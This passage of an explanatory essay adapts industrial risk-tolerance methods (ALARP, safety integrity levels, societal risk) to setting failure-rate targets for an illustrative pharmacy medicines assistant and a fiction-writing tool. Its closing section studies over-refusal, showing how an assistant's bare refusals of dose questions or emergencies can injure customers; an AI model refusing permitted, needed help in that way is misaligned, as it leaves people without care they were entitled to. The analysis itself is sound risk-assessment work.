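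The usual remedy is to allow each accident a tenth of the limit, assuming that a site has about ten accidents of similar importance. This reduces the limit for a worker from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Stanley and colleagues then aim for 1 in 100,000, the middle of the ALARP region, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, on a logarithmic scale. They admit that dividing by ten is a generic rule and will often be wrong.

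By the same rule, a customer's yearly risk of death from doses overstated by the medicines assistant could be at most 1 in 100,000. Missed drug interactions and false reassurance about a serious symptom would each be allowed their own tenth of the total tolerable risk. The rule works only if there are about ten hazards, which is hard to be sure of when customers can ask the system anything.

One person's risk is no less tolerable because others share it. If the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000, it is still 1 in 100,000 for each of ten people exposed to the same accident. Some analysts mistakenly tighten it to 1 in 1,000,000. The number of people matters to a separate measure, societal risk, which counts the total harm.

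Errors like these can leave a plant without enough protection or make its owner buy equipment it doesn't need. Stanley and colleagues have seen SIL 3 mistakenly specified in studies of minor accidents, and targets that sometimes differed by orders of magnitude between similar sites. Companies set their own criteria, which are not laid down in law. The consultants' main recommendation is that every assessment should explain which criteria it uses and where they came from.

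### Small risks spread over many people

If a large chemical plant exposes each of 500 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death per year, one of them will die about every 2,000 years. If the medicines assistant exposes each of its 250,000 users to the same risk, one will die about every four years, although each person's risk is at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. At the public limit of 1 in 10,000, about 25 users would die every year, enough to put any pharmacy out of business. A service with 100 million users would cause 100 deaths a year even at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

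Limits on individual risk cannot detect this, because they stay the same however many people use the service. HSE has published a fixed point for societal risk, which Stanley and colleagues report: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years. Later HSE guidance extends this point into a line on which the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For accidents that kill at least one person, the line is at

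50 × (1 / 5,000) = 0.01 a year,

or once in a century. The broadly acceptable region starts a hundred times lower.

One death every four years is 25 times above that line. To meet it, the assistant would have to reduce each user's yearly risk to 1 in 25 million. That is probably too strict, because HSE drew the line for single industrial sites and a national service reaches far more people. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads when HSE wrote its 1992 document, and people kept driving. But a single wrong entry in the assistant's leaflets could give the same bad advice to hundreds of customers before anyone noticed, which would resemble an industrial disaster more than separate road accidents.

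Individual risk also differs between groups, so each group needs its own figure. Stanley and colleagues calculate it as

deaths per accident × accidents a year / number of people who share the risk.

They give the example of an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician faces the higher risk, because there are only eight technicians, while 30 operators share the shifts. An operator's chance of being among the dead is 6/30, or 0.2, and a technician's is 4/8, or 0.5. Similarly, if the assistant's one death in four years always occurred among 5,000 customers with failing kidneys, their yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000. That is 50 times the average for all users and only a factor of two below the public limit.

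### Comparison with what the service replaces

A customer who can't ask the assistant is still at risk, because they may ask a busy pharmacist, search the web or guess. HSE makes a similar point about nuclear power, saying that people who reject one risk are usually choosing another and should compare the two. A deployer can therefore ask whether its service would cause less harm than the alternatives.

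Comparing models with people is fair only if both face the same cases and are scored the same way. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) did this with a benchmark of 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts graded the possible clinical actions for each case by how much they would help or harm the patient. The best of the 31 language models tested were safer than generalist physicians by an average of 9.7 percentage points. But the weakest gave advice that could have caused severe harm in about 22% of cases, so the result supports using particular models, not language models in general. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, which a deployer would miss if it checked only for false statements.

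Specialist consultations are unlike conversations at a pharmacy counter, so the chain would need its own baseline. Suppose pharmacists give a harmful answer to 1 dose question in 500, and customers who search the web reach a harmful conclusion 1 time in 50. If 70% of the assistant's users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist and 30% would have searched, the baseline is

0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0074,

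or about 1 in 135. The assistant's illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 is more than seven times better. Against pharmacists alone, it is only twice as good. If the chain then cuts its counter staff because the assistant is popular, the pharmacist becomes the right comparison for most customers.

The alternatives differ for other services. At three in the morning, someone who can't use a crisis line's assistant may have nobody to talk to, which would justify tolerating more failures than in a daytime service with counsellors on duty. A novelist who can't use a writing tool loses some convenience and is hardly any safer, so comparing the tool with its alternative gives little reason to tolerate serious harm from it.

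Setting limits by comparison with the existing service has weaknesses. If that service is bad, a model that is only slightly better would pass. The comparison also ignores how errors are distributed. Pharmacists make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them, whereas a model can repeat one mistake in every branch. Beating the existing service is a sensible minimum, but an ALARP duty would still require the chain to do better if it reasonably could.

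### Weighing costs and benefits

The middle region of HSE's scheme needs some way to decide when a further safeguard costs too much. Suppose the chain considers having a pharmacist read every answer to the assistant's 20,000 dose questions a year, at £3 each. The £60,000 would prevent 18 of the 20 yearly failures. If one failure in four leads to a hospital visit, and the chain values avoiding a visit at £10,000, the benefit is

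18 × 0.25 × £10,000 = £45,000.

An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects the review, because it costs £60,000 and its benefit is worth £45,000. The British ALARP test is stricter. Stanley and colleagues explain that an operator that declines a safeguard must show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A cost one third higher than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, so the chain should pay for the review.

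The answer depends heavily on the share of failures that lead to a hospital visit, which the chain would struggle to measure. If only one in 40 does, the benefit falls to £4,500 and the cost is 13 times the benefit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list how to treat such uncertainty as one of three value judgements behind any limit, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how far the cost of safeguards should count. They are concerned with the most advanced models and harms such as terrorism, for which they consider risk estimates still highly unreliable, so they recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them. A pharmacy has better data, because hospitals and regulators already record medication errors, but it must make the same three judgements.

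Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. HSE's example is a dam, which endangers the people living below it and benefits people much further away. The chain saves on wages while its customers bear the risk of a wrong dose. Some authorities correct for this by protecting vulnerable people more strictly. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet tighter limits where a school, hospital or prison is at risk. Who gains and who loses matters less for the writing tool, because its users get most of the benefit and suffer most of the failures.

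### What European law requires

In some industries, an authority sets the tolerable failure rate. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for language models.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks until the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 26 requires deployers of such systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Neither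 article specifies an acceptable level of risk or a tolerable failure rate.

Many language model services fall outside both articles. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit. AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. A medicines assistant might qualify as high-risk if it counted as a medical device, but one that only explains patient leaflets might not, and a fiction-writing tool normally would not.

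The two articles do not apply yet either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The July 2026 European Union amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 26.

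Those standards matter because a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. By October 2026 only one of the high-risk standards had appeared, on quality management. The risk management standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page, public consultation on the draft in Germany ended on 11 November. Unless the final version specifies them, a provider that follows the standard in full will still have to choose its own acceptable risk levels.

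Deployers can't take an acceptable failure rate from the model's developer either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies in which 12 developers explain how they will prevent catastrophic harm. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that an outsider could measure.

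### Pass marks that already exist

Some researchers have published thresholds for particular services. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King, Banks and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a text-messaging programme in Utah that encourages people to stop smoking. The team had added GPT-4o to the programme and liked its answers, but the project's leaders wanted a concrete test before letting patients use it.

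A different company's model wrote 100 questions that users might ask, four on each of 25 topics, and 50 questions unrelated to smoking. Three experts then independently reviewed each of the assistant's answers. They counted an answer as problematic if it contained invented information or biased language, gave specific medical advice, or failed to refer the user to the right service. The assistant would pass if no more than 5% of the answers in each set were judged problematic by two or more experts, and if the experts agreed closely enough with one another. Any one expert could also send an answer for urgent review if it seemed dangerous.

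The English version passed, with 3 problematic answers out of 100 and 2 out of 50. The Spanish version failed, because only 68 of its 100 answers had no problems and the experts often disagreed. The team had translated only some of the reference documents into Spanish. The researchers had set the threshold beforehand, which made it hard to excuse that result.

The 5% figure has little justification. King and colleagues call their parameters pragmatic starting points and say that clinical services may need stricter ones. For the medicines assistant, failing on 5% of hazardous demands would mean 1,000 failures a year instead of 20. The two figures count different things, though. The three English answers that failed had only mentioned an app outside the recommended services. The urgent review is the main safeguard against serious harm, but a test of 100 questions is too small for it to work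 reliably. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000 would give none in such a test about 90% of the time.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a stricter figure in AILuminate (2025), a benchmark that grades models on their responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. A model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the benchmark's rules. The other grades depend on how the model's violation rate compares with that of a reference system made from existing models. "Very Good" means less than half the reference rate, "Good" up to 1.5 times, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" anything above that.

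The figure for "Excellent" matches the medicines assistant's illustrative 1 in 1,000, but AILuminate mostly tests whether a model goes along with hazardous requests, not whether it gets doses right. The middle grades show only how a model compares with other models, which might all be unsafe for a particular use. A deployer could reasonably use the grades to rule out poor models, but would still need its own limit.

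### Fixing the number before the test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) examined AI rules in the EU, China and the United States, as well as the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and found that none defines acceptable risk as a quantity. They want a public authority to set that quantity. Before anyone tests a system, the authority would publish the highest failure probability it will accept, called δ, and the range of inputs over which the limit applies. A statistical method would then calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ.

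Setting the limit before testing matters because a developer that already knows its results is tempted to call them acceptable. Publishing the limit also lets someone else repeat the test and overturn the certificate. Levy and Perl compare this limit, δ, to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They argue that developers already make such choices when they decide how to train a model and when to release it, but outsiders cannot see or challenge them.

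Their proposal leaves the hardest part to others. They say the authority should choose its figure through a legitimate process, but they don't say what that process should be or how to get from a hazard to a number. Their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, simply adopts aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. That figure would be very hard to verify. Levy and Perl suggest calculating the number of tests in advance with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. For a failure probability of one in a billion per test and 99% confidence, it gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests, even if the system never fails.

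The method is also harder to apply to language models, because it assumes that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve when testers make small changes to the input. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often didn't fit one. In one check the estimates were still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points, but without the bell curve the method offers no formal guarantee. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. The case for setting the limit first still holds, because a deployer can do that with any method of testing. The chain's directors could record the tolerable rate and their reasons before they see any results.

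### Accepting a risk for someone else

HSE holds that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about it, and that experts should give them the best available advice. Many experts at the time disagreed. Some thought risk figures were too uncertain for the public to grasp, and others that discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother people. HSE replied that many people were already worried about industrial risks and were entitled to an accurate account of them.

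People also expect much lower risks from other people's activities than from their own. By HSE's figures, someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend takes a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit for the neighbours of a plant. A novelist who switches on a writing tool's darkest settings resembles the climber, because the novelist chooses deliberately and bears most of the consequences. A pharmacy customer is closer to the neighbour. The customer chose to open the chat but doesn't know how often it gives a wrong dose, and a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't include that rate. If a parent follows the advice for a toddler, the toddler bears the risk without having chosen it.

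The chain is badly placed to decide alone, since it gains from a lenient limit and its customers bear the harm from failures. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risks to society. Regulators face pressure too. According to Stanley and colleagues, Britain's chemical industry warned that strict limits on societal risk could put it at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. But a regulator can at least hear from both sides and be held accountable for the result.

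Until a regulator sets a figure for services like the medicines assistant, the pharmacy chain could consult on its own figure, as HSE did. HSE published a document with its proposed limits in 1988, invited comments, and published every comment it received. The Hinkley Point inquiry examined the document in public, and HSE revised it in light of the inquiry's findings and the comments. The chain could do this on a smaller scale with patients' groups, parents and its own pharmacists. It would have to tell them the proposed failure rate and how many people a year that rate would be likely to harm.

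## Working from hazards to a target rate for one deployment

So far the medicines assistant's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 hazardous demands has been an assumption. To decide whether to tolerate that rate, the pharmacy chain has to estimate how often customers ask a question where a bad answer could cause harm, what they do with a bad answer, and how many would be harmed. All the numbers for the assistant below are illustrative.

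### Bounding the service

Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each application, within a written operational design domain, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" aircraft. Khlaaf's template for the domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or pregnancy, and assets such as personal data.

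One real pharmacy service publishes much of this information. The Canadian retailer Loblaw launched an assistant called PC Chat in September 2026. Loblaw's PC Health service offers it in English and French, only to residents of Canada aged 18 or over. PC Chat answers questions about symptoms, medicines and pharmacy services, and it can book some appointments and request some refills. It does not diagnose or prescribe, and PC Health tells people not to use it in an emergency.

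PC Chat received more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). At that rate, and assuming five questions per conversation, it would hold about a million conversations a year, the same as the invented assistant.

The invented chain might write its own domain like this:

| Part of the domain | Medicines assistant |
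|---|---|
| Users | Adults asking for themselves or for someone in their care |
| Tasks | Doses, interactions and side effects of medicines the chain supplies; stock and opening hours |
| Language | English |
| Sources and tools | Patient leaflets, stock lookup, handover to a pharmacist; no access to customers' records |
| Excluded uses | Diagnosis, prescribing, changing a prescribed dose |
| Response to anything excluded | Refer to a pharmacist, or to urgent care if there are danger signs |

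Each line affects the hazards. The stop-smoking service described earlier passed its test in English and failed it in Spanish, so adding a language would require a new assessment. Access to records, such as the pharmacy history that PC Chat's users can link, could let an assistant warn about a drug the customer forgot to mention. But customers might then expect such warnings and take silence to mean that a combination is safe.

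*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on AI agents, argues that leaving the domain invalidates every safety guarantee that depends on it. When a plan goes outside the domain, the proposed design keeps only the part that is still inside. Similarly, if a customer asks for an antihistamine dose and a diagnosis of a rash, the assistant could give the dose and refer the customer to a pharmacist about the rash.

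Customers will still ask about excluded subjects. In a June survey of 1,919 chatbot users, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that half use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. Someone with chest pain may well describe it in a pharmacy's chat window, whatever the terms of use. The chain therefore can't leave emergencies out of its hazard analysis just because the service excludes them. The assistant's tasks have to include recognising an emergency and sending the customer to urgent care.

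### Listing the hazards

Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every category of the domain and how the categories combine, even where they see no risk at first. For example, combining pregnancy with painkillers leads them to consider a customer who asks about ibuprofen without mentioning that she is pregnant. For each hazard, the assessors record the source, the trigger, the people involved and the possible consequences. They then rate the risk before and after adding safeguards.

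The rating combines one of four severity classes with one of five frequency bands. It helps in deciding which hazards to deal with first but is too coarse to set a target. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the "occasional" band covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so a safeguard could make a failure fifty times rarer without changing the rating.

Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to later work and calls finding the failure probabilities of AI systems an open problem. The chain can set a target without solving that problem, because we calculate the acceptable failure probability from facts about customers and medicines. Checking whether the assistant meets the target requires estimating its actual failure probability, which is the problem Khlaaf describes.

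The chain also has to define what counts as a demand and as a failure for each hazard. Zhao recommends stating where a conversation starts and ends, and how to count one that the user abandons or that the system passes to a person. The chain could count each conversation in which a customer asks about a dose or a combination of drugs as one demand. The assistant fails if it gives a dose above the leaflet's maximum, or omits a serious interaction that the leaflet lists, and does not correct the error before the conversation ends. Handing the customer to a pharmacist in time does not count as a safety failure.

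### From a wrong answer to an injury

Hazard A is a wrong dose or a missed interaction. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, and verapamil, a blood pressure drug. But Paxlovid slows the body's removal of verapamil, so blood pressure can fall dangerously low.

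An answer like that injures someone only if the customer believes it, takes both drugs without asking a pharmacist, and then reacts badly. Many wrong answers don't lead to injury. Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info*, reports research in which Copilot's and Gemini's answers to medicines questions were typically worse than those of specialist pharmacists, but mostly carried a low risk of harming patients.

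The expected number of injuries is a product of four factors:

injuries a year = demands a year × probability of failure × share of users who act on the failure unchecked × share of those who suffer the injury

The largest tolerable probability of failure is the tolerable number of injuries divided by the other three factors. The same calculation gave the target for the pressure vessel's shutdown.

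The 20,000 hazardous demands used so far are all questions of this kind. Suppose 10% of customers who receive a wrong answer act on it without checking, 5% of those suffer a serious injury, and the chain has decided to tolerate 0.1 such injuries a year, or one in ten years. The target for hazard A is

0.1 / (20,000 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.001,

or 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

Hazard B is an emergency that the assistant does not send to urgent care, such as a customer who describes the signs of a stroke and receives advice about headache tablets. Suppose this kind of conversation occurs 5,000 times a year, 20% of customers who don't get the warning delay seeking help, and 5% of those die or suffer permanent disability. Because the harm is worse, the chain tolerates only 0.01 cases a year. This equals the line the Health and Safety Executive's guidance implies for accidents that kill at least one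 person. The target is

0.01 / (5,000 × 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000. Hazard B arises a quarter as often as hazard A, but its target is five times stricter.

### Where cost sets the limit

In hazard C, the model tells a customer that a branch has a product, such as sun cream, when it has none. The customer wastes a trip, but nobody is hurt. The chain therefore can't base the target on a limit on injuries, so it compares the cost of each improvement with the losses it prevents.

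Suppose customers ask about stock 100,000 times a year, half of those who get a wrong answer make the trip, and a wasted trip costs them £8 in time and fares. The assistant starts with an error rate of 3%. A more frequent stock update would reduce it to 1% for £6,000 a year and save

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × £8 = £8,000,

so it is worth buying. A further check would reduce the rate to 0.2% for £10,000, but save only £3,200. The chain stops at 1 in 100. If the further check became cheap, the target would tighten, although the harm to customers had not changed.

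The severity classes in the next table are Khlaaf's.

| Hazard | Severity | Demands a year | Act unchecked | Harmed if they act | Tolerable cases a year | Target | Failures a year at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong dose or missed interaction | Major | 20,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| B. Emergency not sent to urgent care | Catastrophic | 5,000 | 20% | 5% | 0.01 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 |
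| C. Wrong stock information | Minor | 100,000 | 50% | 100% | Set by cost | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

Each target covers all causes of its hazard combined, as the tolerable frequency did at the fuel terminal. The list may be incomplete, since customers can type anything.

Every calculation in the chain should use the same assumptions, which is easy to get wrong. The earlier cost-benefit example for pharmacist review assumed that one failure in four led to a hospital visit. But if only 10% of customers act on a wrong answer, no more than about one failure in ten can lead to a visit. The review would then save at most £18,000 a year instead of £45,000. It would still cost £60,000, so the case for paying a pharmacist to read every dose answer would be much weaker.

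### A good average can hide a dangerous service

Hazard A's target is an average over very different customers. In the earlier example, 10% of the hazardous demands concerned children's doses, and the assistant failed on 0.55% of those and 0.05% of the rest. Its overall failure rate was therefore 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which met the target exactly.

Suppose a wrong dose that someone acts on seriously injures 3% of adults and 23% of children, which still averages 5% across all the demands. The twenty failures a year consist of 9 for adults and 11 for children, so the expected number of serious injuries is

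(9 × 0.10 × 0.03) + (11 × 0.10 × 0.23) = 0.28.

That is nearly three times the tolerable figure, even though the assistant meets its target. The single target is inadequate because it is calculated as if failures were spread evenly, when in this example they are concentrated among the people they hurt most.

Separate targets correct this. The chain tolerates 0.1 injuries in 20,000 demands, or 5 in a million. If it allows every demand the same risk, the targets become

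0.000005 / (0.10 × 0.03) = 0.0017 for adults, and

0.000005 / (0.10 × 0.23) = 0.00022 for children,

or about 1 in 600 and 1 in 4,600. The adult rate of 0.05% passes comfortably, while the children's rate is about 25 times too high. The chain could improve the assistant's answers about children, or take those questions out of its domain and hand them to a pharmacist.

### How far the target moves

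The share of customers who act on a wrong answer unchecked resembles controllability in the car industry's ratings, since it describes how often people avert the harm themselves. It is probably the hardest input in hazard A to guess well. With everything else fixed, the target changes as follows:

| Customers who act on a wrong answer unchecked | Target for hazard A | Failures a year at the target |
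|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 5% | 1 in 500 | 40 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,500 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 in 10,000 | 4 |

The target failure rate varies by a factor of 50 across the plausible range for the share of customers who act without checking. If the chain builds the system to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and half its customers act without checking, it should expect 0.5 serious injuries a year, five times what it meant to tolerate. Errors in different inputs also multiply, so if the share of customers who act and the share of them who are injured are both twice the assumed figures, there will be four times as many injuries.

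Published evidence suggests that 10% may be too low for the share of users who act on a wrong dose. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short medical exchanges with a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Between 11% (for heartburn) and 36% (for a headache with disturbed vision) judged the inaccurate advice to be accurate. If users believed wrong doses at these rates and always acted on them, the target would be between about 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 3,600. But the exchanges were hypothetical and concerned symptoms rather than doses, and the researchers labelled the advice themselves without having a clinician check it. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion, so it isn't safe to assume that adding one reduces the share who act.

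A poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, suggests a higher figure. In it, about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Many of them presumably had minor complaints or received good answers, so 42% is a poor estimate of how many would follow dangerous advice.

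For hazard B, surveys have asked people whether AI has led them to put off care. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Saudi survey, 22.3% of participants had postponed seeing a physician because an AI tool reassured them. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* found that 285 of 2,460 adults had deferred or cancelled care because of AI advice, which is about 19% of the 1,525 who had ever used AI for such advice. Both results are close to the illustrative 20%, but they count people who have ever delayed care, most of whom probably weren't having an emergency. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, asked Polish adults a similar question and cautioned that a skipped visit is not evidence that the person needed care.

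How much people say they trust AI doesn't reliably show how they act on it. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, yet about 14 million US adults say they skipped a healthcare visit after using it.

### What the chain could measure

The number of demands is the easiest input to measure. Before launch, the chain could count the questions that customers ask its pharmacists by telephone. After launch, reviewers could read a random sample of conversations. If 40 out of 2,000 concern doses or interactions, the true yearly number of demands is probably between 14,000 and 27,000, and the target for hazard A varies by less than a factor of two across that range.

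The same sample would contain only about 10 emergencies, which is consistent with about 2,400 to 9,200 emergencies a year, so the target for hazard B could be from about 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Zhao suggests collecting extra examples of rare but serious demands, as long as the analysis corrects for the oversampling. The chain could search its records for phrases such as "chest pain", read the matches, and check a random sample of the remaining conversations for emergencies the search missed.

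The chain could learn how often customers act on wrong answers by asking them. When a reviewer finds a dangerous answer, a pharmacist has to contact the customer anyway and can ask what they did next. This evidence would build up slowly, because the assistant should produce only twenty such failures a year and reviewers won't find them all. If 2 out of 20 customers had acted, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Experiments like Denecke and Gabarron's can supply more data sooner, ideally with real leaflets and questions about doses.

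The chain can't learn the injury share from its own customers, because at the target rate it would see only one serious injury from hazard A in ten years. It could instead ask a panel of pharmacists and doctors to estimate, for each of a few hundred wrong answers from testing, how likely the answer would be to injure someone who followed it. For common overdoses, the chain could check the panel's estimates against hospital and poisons-centre records.

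Until the chain has better evidence on these inputs, it would be prudent to calculate the target from pessimistic values. For hazard A, 36% of customers acting unchecked is a more defensible starting point than 10%, and it would require a target of about 1 failure in 3,600.

### Why no safety integrity level fits

The assistant faces demands too often for the per-demand table of safety integrity levels (SILs) to apply. Hazard A alone produces a demand about every 26 minutes.

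A per-demand target also depends on how often the system is used. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, show this for a gas plant's pressure protection. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the largest tolerable failure probability per demand falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, and the requirement changes from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The tolerable number of failures per hour stays the same. They note that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, permits either measure above one demand a year without explaining how to choose between them. Likewise, if the assistant's conversations doubled and the chain still tolerated only 0.1 injuries a year, the target for hazard A would tighten to 1 in 2,000.

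The hourly scale doesn't help either, because hazard A, at about 0.002 failures an hour, is far outside its bands, and hazard B, at about 0.0001, is outside them too. Bishop complained in 2005 that the bands left out legitimate safety systems, and suggested starting the lowest level at 0.001 failures an hour. Hazard B would fit that extended band, but hazard A would still be too frequent.

Such frequent failures can be tolerable only because most injure nobody. At hazard A's target, 199 in 200 failures end without a serious injury. The customer's caution reduces the risk, as calm weather did at the fuel terminal. This protection is weaker than it appears, because customers may check less as they come to trust the assistant.

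The probability of failure per demand is still a useful target for a language model, even without a SIL. Unlike a seized valve, a model that gets one question wrong usually gets the next one right, so the chain can count failures directly and multiply their rate by the number of demands to estimate the total. The chain should publish the rate, the unit and the hazard together, without a SIL.

### The same model in a fiction-writing tool

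Suppose another company puts the same model into a tool for novelists, which also holds a million conversations a year. Its domain is drafting and editing fiction, and it excludes medical advice. Perhaps 1,000 of its conversations mention a drug dose, and 1 writer in 1,000 would take the dose as advice for real life. With the pharmacy's other figures, the target for a wrong dose is

0.1 / (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05) = 2.

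Even if every dose in every story were wrong, the expected harm would be below the tolerable figure, so the tool needs no limit on wrong doses. The filter that checks doses against leaflets, which is essential in the pharmacy, would serve no purpose here.

The tool has serious hazards of its own, however. A user at risk of suicide may write about it as a character's story, and the tool may continue the scene without noticing. Suppose this happens in 500 conversations a year. With the same shares and tolerable frequency as hazard B, the target is

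0.01 / (500 × 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.002,

or 2 in 1,000. This is ten times looser than the pharmacy's target for emergencies, only because the conversations are ten times rarer. The person in danger would face ten times the risk. A company that considers this unfair can allow each demand the same risk, as in the children's example, and would then use 2 in 10,000 for both services. Neither target covers deliberate attacks, such as using a story as a pretext for extracting instructions for a weapon.

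The developer's own failure rate for the model would suit neither company. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* cites earlier studies of general chatbots in which creative writing and role play made up 21% of prompts, and health and advice made up 5%. A rate averaged over that mix would give fiction about four times the weight of health, a ratio far too low for the novelists' tool and far too high for the pharmacy.

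## Setting the tolerable rate of over-refusal

The medicines assistant could meet its target for hazard A by refusing every question about doses, so the chain also needs a limit on over-refusal.

Functional safety is less helpful for setting this limit. A spurious trip occurs when a safety function acts although nothing is wrong, as when a faulty sensor shuts down a compressor that was running normally. IEC 61508 sets no level for spurious trips, because a SIL covers only the failures that leave people unprotected. Operators decide how many to tolerate, mainly based on what a shutdown costs. Some use an unofficial scale, the spurious trip level, which each company adjusts to its own finances. A company might accept a probability of up to 1 in 10 where a needless shutdown costs a few hundred thousand euros, but require less than 1 in a million where it costs more than €20 million.

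An oversensitive shutdown system in a chemical plant can add risk as well as cost money, because operators have to restart the plant after each trip, and starting up and shutting down are the most dangerous phases of running one. A refusal by a language model affects only one person, but refusals are far more frequent than trips. At a rate of 1%, the medicines assistant would refuse 10,000 conversations a year, and the harm depends on what those customers do next. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones for the assistant.

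### When a refusal can injure someone

A customer who can't find out whether a branch stocks sun cream loses a few minutes. A customer who can't find out a dose has to look elsewhere and may get it wrong. The calculation that gave targets for wrong answers also works for refusals:

injuries a year = requests a year × probability of refusal × share of refused customers who then do something dangerous × share of those who suffer an injury

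For dose questions, the earlier assumptions supply the inputs. Customers without the assistant reach a harmful conclusion 0.74% of the time, 10% of those act on it unchecked, and 5% of those suffer a serious injury. If the chain tolerates 0.1 such injuries a year, the highest tolerable refusal rate is

0.1 / (20,000 × 0.0074 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.135,

or about 1 in 7.

Other refusals are more dangerous. Suddenly stopping benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Xanax, can cause seizures in long-term users. Suppose 1,000 customers a year write that they are running out of such a medicine, that 20% of those who get a bare refusal stop abruptly, and that 5% of those come to serious harm. The limit is then 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. A bare refusal in an emergency is already a failure under hazard B, since the customer doesn't hear that they need urgent care.

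| What the assistant refuses, offering no other help | Requests a year | Serious injuries per refusal | Tolerable cases a year | Highest tolerable refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose or interaction question | 20,000 | 0.000037 | 0.1 | 1 in 7 |
| Running out of a medicine that is dangerous to stop | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Emergency | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Stock question | 100,000 | None | Set by cost | Set by cost |

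The limit for dose questions is so loose that the chain would want a lower rate for cost reasons alone. In the next two rows, over-refusal is itself a hazard and needs a target like any other hazard.

These figures all assume that the customer gets only a refusal. If the assistant connects the customer to a pharmacist instead, most of the danger disappears and the chain pays for a few minutes of the pharmacist's time. On a crisis line, even a polite change of subject may do harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, counts such redirection as refusal and looks for ways to keep boundaries "without compounding distress or undermining pathways to care".

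### Evidence from medicine

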